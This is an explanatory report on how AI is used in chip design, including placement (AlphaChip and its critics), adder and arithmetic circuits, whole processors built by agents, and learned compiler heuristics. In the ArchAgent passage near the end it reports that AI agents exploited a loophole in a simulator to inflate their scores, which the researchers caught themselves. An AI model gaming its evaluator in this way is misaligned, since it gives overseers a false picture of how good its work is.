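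AlphaChip also used far more hardware. It ran on eight GPUs and several hundred processor threads, while annealing needed only one server. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, $33.06 an hour for AlphaChip and $3.21 for annealing, the BlackParrot layout cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing. The expense matters mainly because AlphaChip's layout was not better, since a chip company would gladly pay $2,100 for a better one. Annealing used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip and the Cadence placer used 30 percent less, although annealing had twice AlphaChip's total negative slack.

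### The criticisms and the replies

In their rebuttal, Goldie and colleagues mainly object that the 2023 study tested AlphaChip without pre-training it on any chips. They compare this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. Pre-training had saved Google more than 30 hours on Ariane.

The rerun shows that the complaint had merit. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the pre-trained AlphaChip used 31 percent less wire than the version trained from scratch. On two of the largest tests, the pre-trained network produced a usable layout where training from scratch failed. But the pre-trained version still did worse than the alternatives, and on Ariane pre-training did not make training noticeably faster, contrary to Google's result.

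The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the researchers recommend pre-training on a company's own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried a version of this with seven copies of Ariane, flipping or shifting the input and output connections, and got worse layouts than with Google's checkpoint. Attempts to pre-train on more varied copies of MemPool did not converge. Copies of one processor are a poor substitute for years of a company's past designs, though, so AlphaChip might still gain more from pre-training inside Google than anyone has managed outside it.

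**Computing power.** AlphaChip learns from practice layouts that many parallel processes generate. The 2023 study ran 26 of these processes, while Google ran 512, and it used half as many GPUs as Google. Goldie and colleagues added that four of the six training runs had visibly stopped too early. The rerun used 256 processes and trained for up to twice as many rounds as Google's instructions suggest. It kept to eight GPUs, the setup that a later paper by Google researchers recommended.

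Google has published one test that allows a direct check of whether AlphaChip was trained enough, a version of Ariane for a real 7-nanometre process. Cheng and colleagues' pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761 on it, better than the 0.787 from Google's reference run. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results on Ariane, but the larger designs have no reference run for comparison.

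**Initial placements from a commercial tool.** The public AlphaChip code groups standard cells into clusters partly by their positions in a rough layout made earlier by a commercial tool. The 2021 paper did not mention this step. When the 2023 study instead started from a layout with every component at the same point, AlphaChip's wires were about 7 to 10 percent longer. Markov took this as evidence that the results relied on commercial software.

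Goldie and colleagues replied that placing everything at one point ruins the clustering, and that the fair test is to skip the initial placement. When they skipped it on a TPU block, wire length changed by less than 1 percent and timing hardly changed. The updated assessment supports them. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, AlphaChip did at least as well without initial positions as with them, and its wires were 5 percent shorter. The paper should have described the initial placement, but that step does not account for AlphaChip's performance.

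**Older chip technology.** AlphaChip's developers designed it for processes of 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities. They argued that tests at 45 and 12 nanometres were unrepresentative, and that such tests should at least have used adjusted weights in the proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues had already tried three sets of weights on two of the IBM circuits in 2023, and annealing reached a lower proxy cost every time.

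The 7-nanometre tests gave results similar to the older ones. On Google's own version of Ariane, annealing produced wires 14 percent shorter than AlphaChip's, and the Cadence placer produced wires 21 percent shorter. These are estimates from before routing, since Google's public file lacks the data needed to finish the layout. Because the *Nature* addendum mentioned production blocks with more than 500 macros, the group also joined four copies of Ariane into a design with 532. On that design, annealing took 10 hours and AlphaChip took 189, and annealing's wires were 12 percent shorter.

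The gap in the evidence is now smaller, but it remains. The academic kit is not a factory's real process, the one real 7-nanometre design has no timing data, and Google's current blocks use even newer technology. A result that held from 45 to 7 nanometres could reverse at 3, but nobody has given a specific reason to expect that.

**Proprietary data.** Google has not released the TPU blocks behind its main results. Goldie and colleagues respond that the code is public, that the 2021 paper also tested Ariane, and that secrecy is normal for modern chip designs. They also say that the 2023 study's own 12-nanometre tests used a factory's confidential data, and that the San Diego group had not supplied its 45-nanometre input files despite more than ten requests. Cheng and colleagues concede that nobody can regenerate the clustered versions of those files, because the clustering program produced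 a different result each time it ran. They have since fixed the problem and published their new tests. Google has not made a comparable release. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks showing AlphaChip's performance but did not receive them.

Critics also doubt that a lower proxy cost means a better chip. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues ranked 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and by final measurements. They compared the rankings using the Kendall rank correlation, in which 0 means that two rankings agree on half of all pairs of layouts. The correlation was 0.26 for wire length, 0.20 for the slowest signal, and 0.05 for both power and total negative slack.

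Goldie and colleagues note that these correlations are weak but positive, and that machine learning often succeeds with noisy targets. They also object that the study used one old process and left out layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. In the rerun, which used 30 layouts at 7 nanometres, the correlation was stronger for wire length (0.40) and power (0.32), but only 0.09 for total negative slack. With a correlation that low, the layout with the lower proxy cost has the better timing in about 55 percent of pairs. Minimising the proxy therefore helps somewhat with wire length and power, but hardly at all with timing among layouts that are already fairly good. Annealing has the same weakness as AlphaChip, since both minimise the same cost.

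Goldie and colleagues also object to the comparison with the Cadence placer because it is closed-source software that came out after their method and might have borrowed from it. Cheng and colleagues tested the 2019, 2020 and 2021 generations of Cadence's software on the 7-nanometre Ariane. Even the oldest, which predates the first public version of the AlphaChip paper, produced wires 13 percent shorter than AlphaChip's, though with slightly worse total negative slack.

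### How newer placers fare

AlphaChip has many successors. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists several that use reinforcement learning, including MaskPlace, ChiPFormer, EfficientPlace and MaskRegulate. They differ in how they represent the chip and how they search for a layout, but many of their published tests measure only wire length. Cheng and colleagues complain that such work typically relies on old contest circuits and does not report the finished chip's power and timing.

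ChiPBench, the benchmark mentioned in the previous section, runs six AI placers through the complete flow on 20 circuits. According to Chen and Han's summary, all six produced worse finished layouts than Hier-RTLMP, the macro placer built into the open-source design system OpenROAD. Hier-RTLMP uses the structure of the RTL, such as which blocks belong together and how data flows between them, instead of relying on wire length alone. Markov reports that the benchmark's creators were unable to provide results for AlphaChip itself.

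The test was imperfect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlaceReasoner-Beta*, point out that about half the ChiPBench circuits contain no macros and that the circuits fill only around 30 percent of the available area, compared with 60 to 70 percent in practice. Loose layouts are easier, so the benchmark may miss differences that matter on a crowded chip.

They built their own benchmark from eight open designs, each in a square and an elongated shape, and scored the layouts after routing. Their system uses a vision-language model to propose macro positions from an image of the chip. Other agents check the geometry, run the early stages of the design flow and revise the most promising layouts using the final measurements. On the square chips, the system had the best timing among methods whose layouts broke no manufacturing rules. Compared with classical placers, it cut total negative slack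 by 61 percent on square chips and 53 percent on elongated ones. Chen and Han's timing-aware placer cut total negative slack by 51 percent relative to Hier-RTLMP on five ChiPBench circuits.

Both these 2026 systems were trained on or guided by measurements taken after at least approximate routing, which AlphaChip's reward does not include. The two systems' results are the best public evidence that AI can improve on conventional placement. However, each group tested its own system, Li and colleagues used 45-nanometre technology, and both groups relied on open-source tools. The conventional placers they beat are not necessarily the best a chip company can buy, and the Cadence placer's record against AlphaChip shows how much the choice of placer for comparison matters.

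### What would settle the remaining claims

Google has sent AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in several generations of TPU and in a server processor. This is good evidence that the method works in production, because the TPU team has to deliver chips that run. Goldie and colleagues recall taking a long time to win the team's trust, even after AlphaChip beat human experts on the measurements.

Markov suggests that Google may use AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed, to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because, they argue, TPU efficiency is worth far more to Google than a paper. Even if they are right, production use shows only that the layouts were good enough. Google could test whether AlphaChip made the chips better by using current commercial software to redo the placement of blocks it has already manufactured, then comparing the finished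 layouts.

The evidence does not support a general claim that AlphaChip is better than human experts. Google's evidence supports the claim for many TPU blocks around 2020, but on the public designs the experts had better timing in all nine cases. Both findings could be true. Google had trained its network on earlier TPU blocks, which resemble the new ones far more than they resemble BlackParrot, and its engineers may have worked under different constraints from the experts in the public study.

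Google's blind test is the only direct evidence that favours AlphaChip over the best conventional software. In every public comparison with the Cadence placer, AlphaChip's layouts had longer wires, and in most they had worse timing. Until Google publishes measurements, the reasonable conclusion is that AlphaChip as released does not beat the best conventional placers. Cheng and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether learned methods in general can.

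The two sides still disagree. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since moved to Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that applies AI to chip design, and their rebuttal was published before the rerun with Google's checkpoint. Markov still criticizes AlphaChip but is hopeful about agents that supervise conventional tools.

An outside group could resolve most of the disagreement by repeating Google's blind test under confidentiality agreements. It would choose recent blocks from several companies before seeing any results, and pre-train AlphaChip only on older blocks. Human designers, a strong annealer and the current commercial placers would each get a fixed budget of time and money. The group would measure every layout after complete routing.

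Each automated method would also need several runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the best layout had a total negative slack of 60 nanoseconds and the worst had 355, so a comparison based on a single run can favour either side. Results can be published without revealing a factory's confidential data, as the San Diego group did by reporting its 12-nanometre results as ratios. The vendors' licences are a bigger obstacle, but Cadence has already let that group publish the scripts for its tools. Google could make such a test possible because it has the blocks, the trained network and the human layouts.

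## How far can AI design a chip's logic?

Changing a chip's logic is riskier than changing its layout, because a mistake can make the chip give wrong answers. Companies have therefore started with small arithmetic circuits, where equivalence checking can confirm that the results stay the same and a synthesis tool can quickly measure the gains. Several such circuits are already in manufactured chips. AI has also written whole processors, but most of them exist only in simulation.

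### How Nvidia's agent learned to build adders

An accelerator contains an enormous number of adders, so making each one slightly smaller saves a noticeable amount of silicon. In *PrefixRL* (2022), Roy, Raiman and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent at Nvidia to design adders.

The hard part of addition is the carry. When someone adds 1 to 999 on paper, the carry passes through every column, and the leftmost digit has to wait for it. In a binary adder, each position i receives one bit from each number, a_i and b_i, and computes two signals:

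g_i = a_i AND b_i

p_i = a_i XOR b_i

If g_i is 1, the position generates a carry whatever happens to its right. If p_i is 1, it passes on any carry that arrives. Two neighbouring groups of bits, a high group H and a low group L, combine into one larger group by the rule

G = G_H OR (P_H AND G_L)

P = P_H AND P_L

The larger group generates a carry if the high group does, or if the low group does and the high group passes it on. This rule is associative, so a designer can combine neighbouring groups in any order and still get the right sum. The order affects only the circuit's size and speed. Engineers call these prefix circuits.

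A 64-bit adder that combines one bit after another needs 63 operators, but they form a chain 63 steps long. A well-known design by Jack Sklansky finishes in six steps with 192 operators. The Kogge–Stone design also takes six steps, with 321 operators, but each one sends its result to only a couple of others. In Sklansky's design, one operator has to send its result to 32 others, which slows it down. A vast number of irregular designs lie between these textbook ones.

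PrefixRL's agent searches among them. It represents an adder as a grid in which each cell stands for one possible group of bits. Each move adds or removes a group, and the program then repairs the circuit so that it still adds correctly, though it may be large or slow. After each move, a synthesis tool turns the circuit into gates and reports its area and delay, and the agent's reward depends on how much these improved.

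The agent trains on the synthesis tool's own figures, which avoids the weakness of AlphaChip's proxy cost. But training takes a lot of compute. Nvidia's researchers reported in a 2022 blog post that training for the 64-bit adder took more than 32,000 GPU-hours.

At the same delay, the learned 32-bit adders were up to 16.0 percent smaller than existing designs, and the 64-bit adders were up to 30.2 percent smaller. Roy and colleagues also trained agents with open-source synthesis tools and an open library of gates, then tried the resulting adders in an industrial library. These adders were smaller and faster than those a commercial tool produced, so the agents had learned more than the quirks of one tool. Nvidia reported in the same blog post that its Hopper generation of GPUs contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI.

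The method works only for prefix circuits, though, because the grid can't describe any other kind. For an agent to redesign another kind of circuit, engineers would have to invent a new representation and new rules for keeping the circuit correct.

### AlphaEvolve and the TPU circuit

Language models remove that restriction, because engineers already describe every digital circuit in code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in a 2025 white paper, improves code of any kind. The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate version and gives it one or more scores.

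AlphaEvolve then works in a loop. It builds a prompt from a few earlier programs and their scores, which are stored in a database. Google's Gemini models use the prompt to propose edits. The evaluator runs and scores each edited program, and the promising ones go into the database, where they can seed later rounds. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so the search doesn't settle too early on a single approach.

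This is a form of evolutionary search, which some placers also use. An ordinary evolutionary search changes a design at random, and a random edit to a multiplier's code almost always breaks it. Here, a language model trained on a great deal of code proposes the edits, so they have some chance of working. The results still depend on the evaluator, because the search can exploit any flaw in its scoring.

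For the TPU, AlphaEvolve started with the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix unit. Google's engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and the task was to reduce its area and power further without changing what it does. AlphaEvolve found a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, a running total that can never exceed 1,000 fits in ten bits, so an eleventh would only add wires and gates. The TPU's designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

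According to the white paper, synthesis tools later in the design flow independently made the same saving, so the finished TPU may be no smaller than it would have been without AlphaEvolve. The episode shows only that by 2025 a language model could make a correct improvement to a circuit that experts had already optimized.

### Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits

OpenAI has published the fullest account of AI's part in a commercial chip. The chip, Jalapeño, is an inference accelerator, which runs trained models instead of training new ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom, which has long built chips for other companies, supplied specific knowledge. As OpenAI described the partnership in June 2026, Broadcom handled much of the chip's physical implementation and its networking. Celestica worked on the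 boards and racks.

OpenAI's engineers began using the company's models on the design in early 2025, starting with GPT‑o3 mini. They also used XLS, an open-source hardware language and set of tools that began at Google. In XLS, an engineer writes a function, much as in ordinary programming, without specifying what happens in each clock cycle. A compiler then divides the work into pipeline stages and produces the Verilog. A pipeline stage is the work a circuit does in one clock cycle, and registers hold the intermediate results between stages. XLS suits a language model well because the model can change the arithmetic or the number of stages without rewriting the surrounding code.

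OpenAI gave the details in November 2026. In the matrix unit, one redesigned multiplier used about 15 percent less cell area in synthesis and took one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15 percent smaller and still took two cycles. In the vector unit, which applies simpler operations to long lists of numbers, the models tried alternative logic for adders, multipliers and number conversions. They also moved the boundaries between pipeline stages so that operations could share hardware and store fewer intermediate results. The team estimates that the models' changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13 percent in the vector unit and 10 percent in the matrix unit. The new circuits work in the finished chips.

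Some gains on individual circuits were much larger. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented a 56 percent improvement over a human baseline for one multiplication circuit at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. It doesn't make clear whether the improvement was in area, power or some combination. Gains are smaller for a whole matrix unit, which contains many circuits that the models improved only a little, and smaller still for the whole chip, which contains a lot besides matrix units.

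The 13 and 10 percent figures also cover only standard cells. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* stresses that they apply to logic blocks, not the total chip area. On-chip memory and the connections to other chips take up much of an accelerator. If the matrix unit's standard cells filled 30 percent of the chip, shrinking them by 10 percent would free 3 percent of the chip's area.

Three percent is still useful on Jalapeño because its main die is already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so engineers could not simply have made it bigger. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the better arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing power into the chip on schedule.

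Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs, reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* in August that AI had cut the vector unit's area by 8 percent. Three months later, OpenAI put the cut at 13 percent. Neither explains the difference, and the two figures may rest on different measurements. The baseline matters more, because Shan and colleagues say the comparison is with the initial blocks, which means the team's own first versions. The engineers might have found some of the savings themselves with another few months.

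People made most of the larger decisions. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Tom's Hardware in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the team made pragmatic trade-offs early on and avoided difficult new techniques such as 3D chip stacking. Engineers guided the AI tools throughout and relied on standard EDA software for the final checks before tape-out because, in Ho's view, there is no real alternative today.

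The architecture probably explains most of Jalapeño's performance. Each group of cores sits close to its own slice of memory, so data doesn't have to travel far. In OpenAI's tests on three public models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Units that are a tenth smaller can't account for a gap that wide. Shan and colleagues add that Nvidia's newer Rubin is the fairer comparison, since it uses the same generation of memory. Jalapeño also did more work per watt than Rubin, but the two were about level on output per dollar.

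### Nine months, sixteen months or nineteen

Introducing an interview with Ho in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica (2026) says he has heard that Jalapeño took nine, 16 or 19 months. These figures are compatible because they cover periods with different start and end points.

| Period | Approximate dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out | February to November 2025 | 9 months |
| First hires to tape-out | Mid-2024 to November 2025 | 16 months |
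| Architecture concept to public unveiling | Late 2024 to June 2026 | 18 to 20 months |

Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025. Counting back nine months puts the start of the work in about February 2025, which fits OpenAI's statement that it began using GPT‑o3 mini on the design early that year. In the Tom's Hardware interview, Ho says the work started in November 2025, but that was the month of the tape-out, so the date is presumably a slip.

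Whether nine months is fast depends on the comparison. Ho gives the old norm as 18 months to two years. If that means the time from first RTL to tape-out, Jalapeño took about half as long. If it means a whole project, Jalapeño's 16 months is only a little quicker. OpenAI hired the first engineers in mid-2024 and plans to deploy the first chips at the end of 2026, about 30 months later, which is ordinary by the industry's rule of thumb of 18 to 36 months to market.

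Still, the period that AI could most directly affect was short, especially for a new team with no earlier design to reuse. OpenAI says that, to the best of its knowledge, this was the fastest development cycle ever for a chip of this class. The speed seems to have come from shortening each round of work, in which engineers simulated a workload, changed the RTL, measured the result and verified it. They could make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. Design teams usually avoid big changes that late because each one means repeating verification work.

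AI was only one of the reasons for the short development time. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. OpenAI built only one chip, with all these advantages together, so it's unclear how much time the models alone saved. Ho would not promise nine months for the next chip, but expects it to go faster than it would without AI.

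By August 2026 a revised version of the chip, called B0, was already in the factory. Shan and colleagues report that it delivers roughly 25 percent more performance per watt than the original. Tom's Hardware interprets a gain that large as a sign of oversights in the first design, and adds that outsiders can't tell whether people or AI made them.

### AMD's optimised blocks

AMD's GPUs are a harder test for AI than a new team's first chip, because AMD's engineers have refined them over many generations. OpenAI's models improved the power, performance and area of blocks in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14 percent relative to heavily optimised baselines. The work took less than five months, and OpenAI estimates that the improvement is equivalent to roughly a year of normal progress.

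The models rewrote the blocks' SystemVerilog code, including arithmetic and the logic that controls operations or moves data. After each rewrite, a model used Synopsys' tools to check that the block still behaved as before and to measure the effect on power, speed and area. This is a more capable version of AlphaEvolve's setup, in which a language model proposes a change and conventional software checks whether it is correct and worth keeping.

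AMD has included some of the rewrites in a design it sent for manufacture and added others to its production files for later chips. It also verified gains of less than 10 percent on important blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor (CPU). AMD's willingness to send the changes for manufacture is better evidence than any benchmark, because logic errors are expensive after that point.

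The 14 percent figure is the best result, not the average, and it applies to individual blocks, so it will not make AMD's next GPU 14 percent faster. OpenAI also gives one number for power, speed and size, which trade off against one another. Anyone estimating the effect on a whole chip would need to know whether, for example, a block uses 14 percent less power at the same speed and size or is 14 percent smaller.

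The method works because the tools can compare the new code with AMD's existing RTL. The proof shows that the two versions match, but not that the old one was right. Proving a match is harder when a rewrite changes the timing, as Jalapeño's one-cycle multiplier did, because the two circuits then produce the same answers at different times. A design written from scratch has no earlier version to compare with.

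### Improving a processor or starting again

OpenAI has tested its models on both kinds of task, using two open-source processor cores that follow RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor executes. PicoRV32 is a very compact core for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Ibex is the embedded processor in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Both are complete but small processors, of the kind found in appliances and controllers.

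In the first test each model received a core's original code and had to increase its throughput, the number of instructions it completes per second:

throughput = clock frequency × instructions per cycle

A core's clock speed and the number of instructions it completes per cycle trade off against each other. A core that runs at 400 MHz and completes one instruction every four cycles executes 100 million instructions per second. If a redesign completes one every two cycles but the extra logic slows the clock to 300 MHz, throughput rises to 150 million. If the clock drops to 180 MHz, throughput falls to 90 million.

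According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, a design scored zero if it didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area, and the best design under the test's constraints scored 1.0. In the runs the article describes, a model could use up to 112,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The models were not told which programs the core would run, so they could not tailor the design to them. The evaluation included 9,881 scored runs across the two cores and several token budgets, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Models Boost AMD Chip Design Efficiency by 14 Percent Gains*. GPT‑6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores.

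In the second test, the models had to design the core themselves from a written specification. They scored higher than when they started from the existing code.

The most likely explanation is that the original cores were built for a different purpose. PicoRV32's designer gave up speed to keep the circuit tiny, spreading each instruction over several cycles. A model that edits this code has to undo that choice piece by piece, while a model that starts from the specification can immediately choose a pipeline, which works on several instructions at once. The scoring rules also favour a pipeline, because they allow a core to grow to 16 times its original size.

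Some of the advantage may be lost in a real product. Hardwareluxx reports that the new designs were not always functionally complete, and that nobody had yet put them through thorough physical verification. The claim that they were designed "from scratch" also needs qualifying, because many RISC-V cores are freely available online and the models have probably seen some of them in training. Producing a good design for an instruction set that nobody has implemented before would be harder.

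### Processors from a written brief

AI-designed processors first reached silicon in 2023. Researchers at NYU Tandon designed a chip called QTcore-C1 through conversations with GPT-4, with a person taking part in every exchange, and had it manufactured. The same year, a Chinese group designed a processor without a language model. Its program built a circuit from the inputs and outputs that a correct processor should have. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours* reports that the manufactured chip ran Linux at up to 300 MHz and was roughly as fast as an Intel 486, a processor from 1989.

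AI has already designed processors that work in silicon. It is still unclear how good such processors can be and how much people have to decide beforehand.

Verkor, a startup founded in December 2024 according to Elektroniktidningen, has a system called Design Conductor that directs language models through the stages of a chip project. Verkor gave it a 219-word specification, and twelve hours later it had produced VerCore, a complete RISC-V core with a layout file.

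The specification was short, but it settled most of the architecture. It listed the instructions to support and called for a five-stage pipeline that instructions would enter one at a time and in order. It also specified how to build the registers, limited the core to an average of 1.5 cycles per instruction, and set a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The design did not include the caches (fast memories that hold recently used data).

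The agent did everything after that. It wrote the RTL and the test benches, fixed the bugs it found, revised the design based on the timing reports and ran the open-source layout tools. It compared several versions, including one tuned for speed and one for energy. To verify VerCore, it checked the design cycle by cycle against Spike, a standard simulator that gives the right result for any RISC-V instruction. Having Spike was a large advantage, because a company that designs a new kind of accelerator has to write its own reference model first, and an error in that model would pass into the chip.

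VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* compares its score on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors, with that of a low-end Intel Celeron from 2011. The design exists only in simulation, although Verkor planned to show a version on an FPGA at a conference in July 2026. The layout uses the same academic 7-nanometre design kit as Cheng and colleagues' placement tests, so an engineer or an agent would have to redo it for a real manufacturing process.

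Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* lists some of the agent's weaknesses. It sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if it were ordinary code that runs line by line, although all parts of a circuit operate at once. It optimised a design only when instructed to. VerCore would need more human work before it could go into production. But in a much harder experiment, the system fixed functional and timing problems in a 13-stage processor that executes instructions out of order.

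Others soon did similar work with far fewer resources. Hsu (2026) used a Claude subscription costing at most $200 a month to go from a written specification to a layout with a clock speed of 1.55 GHz. The run took 2 hours and 34 minutes on one desktop computer, with no specially trained model. Because almost anyone can now produce a small core like this, such cores are a poor measure of how advanced an AI company's chip design is.

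Production work also requires commercial tools, which are complicated and have little public documentation for a model to learn from. OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to use EDA software as expert designers do. In the longer term, they plan for agents to run the whole flow of writing, synthesising, checking and improving a circuit. The partnership has so far announced only a tool for engineers, so there is not yet a finished chip from which to judge how far such agents can go alone.

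### Letting agents choose the architecture

Verkor's engineers told their agent to build a conventional five-stage processor, while Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, let its agents choose the architecture. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, people picked the workloads the processor should run well. The agents then read papers and benchmarks, built models in Python and selected one concept to develop. The result, Frostbite, has its own instruction set and works quite differently from an ordinary CPU.

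Conventional processors receive instructions in a sequence and use a lot of circuitry to work out which can safely run at the same time. Frostbite instead uses interaction nets, a way of computing that dates from 1990. Each program takes the form of a network of linked nodes. The processor runs the program by repeatedly replacing pairs of nodes with others according to fixed rules. The pairs never overlap, so the hardware can replace them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer.

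Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. A typical program tries one board at a time. The same search written as an interaction net takes 3,183 small operations, and the longest chain that must run in order has 262. On average, about 12 operations can run at once, without the programmer arranging it.

The agents first described the design in a 141-page document. The team deleted it after the agents had produced the first RTL, because many of its estimates were physically impossible. The agents then wrote the specification in the company's own formal language, which translates into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. English can't precisely specify every detail of a processor. A formal specification can also serve as the reference model, as Spike did for VerCore, though it still has to match what its authors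 intended.

A cluster of four Frostbite tiles averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt of a comparison processor across 25 workloads. The average was 6.02 on the 10 workloads that the agents used to tune the design and 3.83 on the 15 they had not seen. The lower figure is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on new programs, though results on those 15 workloads ranged from 23 times on an image-processing task to 1.15 times on a simple recursive calculation.

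These results come from a simulated 7-nanometre design. The clock speed fell from 800 MHz in early synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout, and the manufactured chip could differ again. Architect Labs can't name the comparison core for legal reasons, but describes it as running instructions in order, two at a time, which makes it a less demanding comparison than a laptop or server processor. Users would also have to compile existing software into interaction nets. Frostbite is the clearest example so far of agents choosing an architecture, but it hasn't yet competed with a good commercial one.

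ArchAgent, a 2026 project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google, used AI agents to design a smaller part of a processor, the cache replacement policy. This rule determines what the processor discards when a cache is full. People have competed for years to write better policies. The researchers built ArchAgent on AlphaEvolve and gave it a competition's simulator and workloads, and ArchAgent wrote the policies.

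In two days, without human help, the system found a policy that raised instructions per cycle by 5.3 percent over the best earlier policy, on recordings of Google's own workloads. On an older and much more heavily studied set of programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent. These policies are new mechanisms, not just new settings for old ones, but they exist only in the simulator. The agents also exploited a loophole in that simulator to get better scores. The researchers had to catch this themselves, because the faulty policy looked like an improvement when judged by its score alone.

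## How does machine learning improve compilers and cluster scheduling?

A compiler can translate most programs into a vast number of correct versions, some much faster than others. Similarly, a cluster scheduler can choose among many machines that could run a given job. Engineers use machine learning to make these choices and leave correctness to ordinary code. A poor choice then wastes time or memory but doesn't produce a wrong result, so these systems carry less risk than AI-written RTL.

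### The choices a compiler makes

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of that function's code. This avoids the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copy, for example when one of the inputs is always the same number. But if 50 places call the function, inlining every call creates 50 copies.

During register allocation, the compiler chooses which variables to keep in registers, the few storage slots that the processor can calculate with directly. When there are more variables than registers, the compiler moves some to memory, and the program loses time storing and reloading them.

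Compilers for AI chips make three further choices, all of which affect how much data the chip has to move. They choose which neighbouring operations to fuse into a single kernel, as Google's compiler did in Toulme's example. They choose a tile size, because most arrays are too large for on-chip memory and a kernel has to work through them in pieces called tiles. They also choose a layout, the order in which memory stores an array's dimensions (row by row or column by column, for a table). If one operation writes its result in rows and the next needs columns, the compiler has to insert a step that rearranges the data.

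A compiler has far too many options to try them all. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2020) reports up to 500,000 valid tile sizes for one kernel and up to 2^40,000 ways of fusing one program. Compilers therefore rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that engineers write and tune by hand.

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why such rules fall short. Engineers can tune a rule on only a limited set of test programs, and they limit the number of program properties it uses to keep the code maintainable. AI chips add a third difficulty. XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, picks tile sizes before it generates the final instructions, so its rule has to estimate how those instructions will overlap, and engineers have to retune it for each new chip.

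Google measured some of the lost performance with an autotuner, a program that tries many options on real TPUs and keeps the fastest. Kaufman and colleagues report that the autotuner made some production models up to 25 percent faster than XLA's default choices did.

### A network that makes the choice

MLGO is Google's system for replacing hand-written rules in LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit that much of the software industry uses. Its first task was to choose which function calls to inline to make the finished program as small as possible.

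The compiler visits function calls in a fixed order. For each one, it calculates 11 numbers, such as how many places call the function and how many of its inputs are constants. A small neural network turns these into a yes-or-no decision on whether to inline the call. Ordinary code handles the cases that affect correctness, such as functions a programmer has marked "never inline".

Nobody knows the best decision for each call, so Trofin and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They first trained the network to imitate LLVM's existing rule, which gave it a reasonable starting point. The compiler then compiled thousands of files with the network's decisions, and the training program adjusted the network's weights, θ, by

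θ ← θ + α × average over files of [(R − B) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here R is the reduction in the file's size, B is the reduction the old rule achieves, and α sets the step size. The sum runs over every decision a that the network made in situation s, and π is the probability it gave that decision. If a file came out smaller than under the old rule, all the decisions in that file become more likely. This is crude, because some of them were probably bad. But the final size is known only after later stages finish, so training cannot credit each decision separately. AlphaChip has the same problem because it gets a single reward per layout.

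The team also tried evolution strategies, which add random noise to the network's weights and compile with each noisy version. They then shift the weights towards the versions that produced smaller programs. This method is simpler because it needs no record of individual decisions, but it took more than 20 times as much computation to reach similar quality.

On a large internal search program, the first method cut code size by 4.95 percent relative to LLVM's strongest size setting, after about 12 hours of training. The best policy, trained using evolution strategies and a deeper network, cut it by 5.94 percent, also relative to that setting, after about 150 hours. The networks also shrank programs they had not trained on, and they still helped four months later, after both the software and the compiler had changed. They add about 1 percent to compile time. Google fixes the weights before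 it releases the compiler, so the same source code always gives the same program.

Google has used MLGO in production in the Fuchsia operating system since about 2020 and in Chrome on Android since mid-2022, according to slides by Trofin, *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*. Qian and Trofin (2022), in a Google post also titled *MLGO*, report that it reduced the size of Fuchsia's C++ code by 6.3 percent. A second network, which chooses the variables to evict from registers, let large data center applications answer 0.3 to 1.5 percent more queries per second. *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, a 2022 panel presentation by Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, reports size savings of up to 20 percent in the best case.

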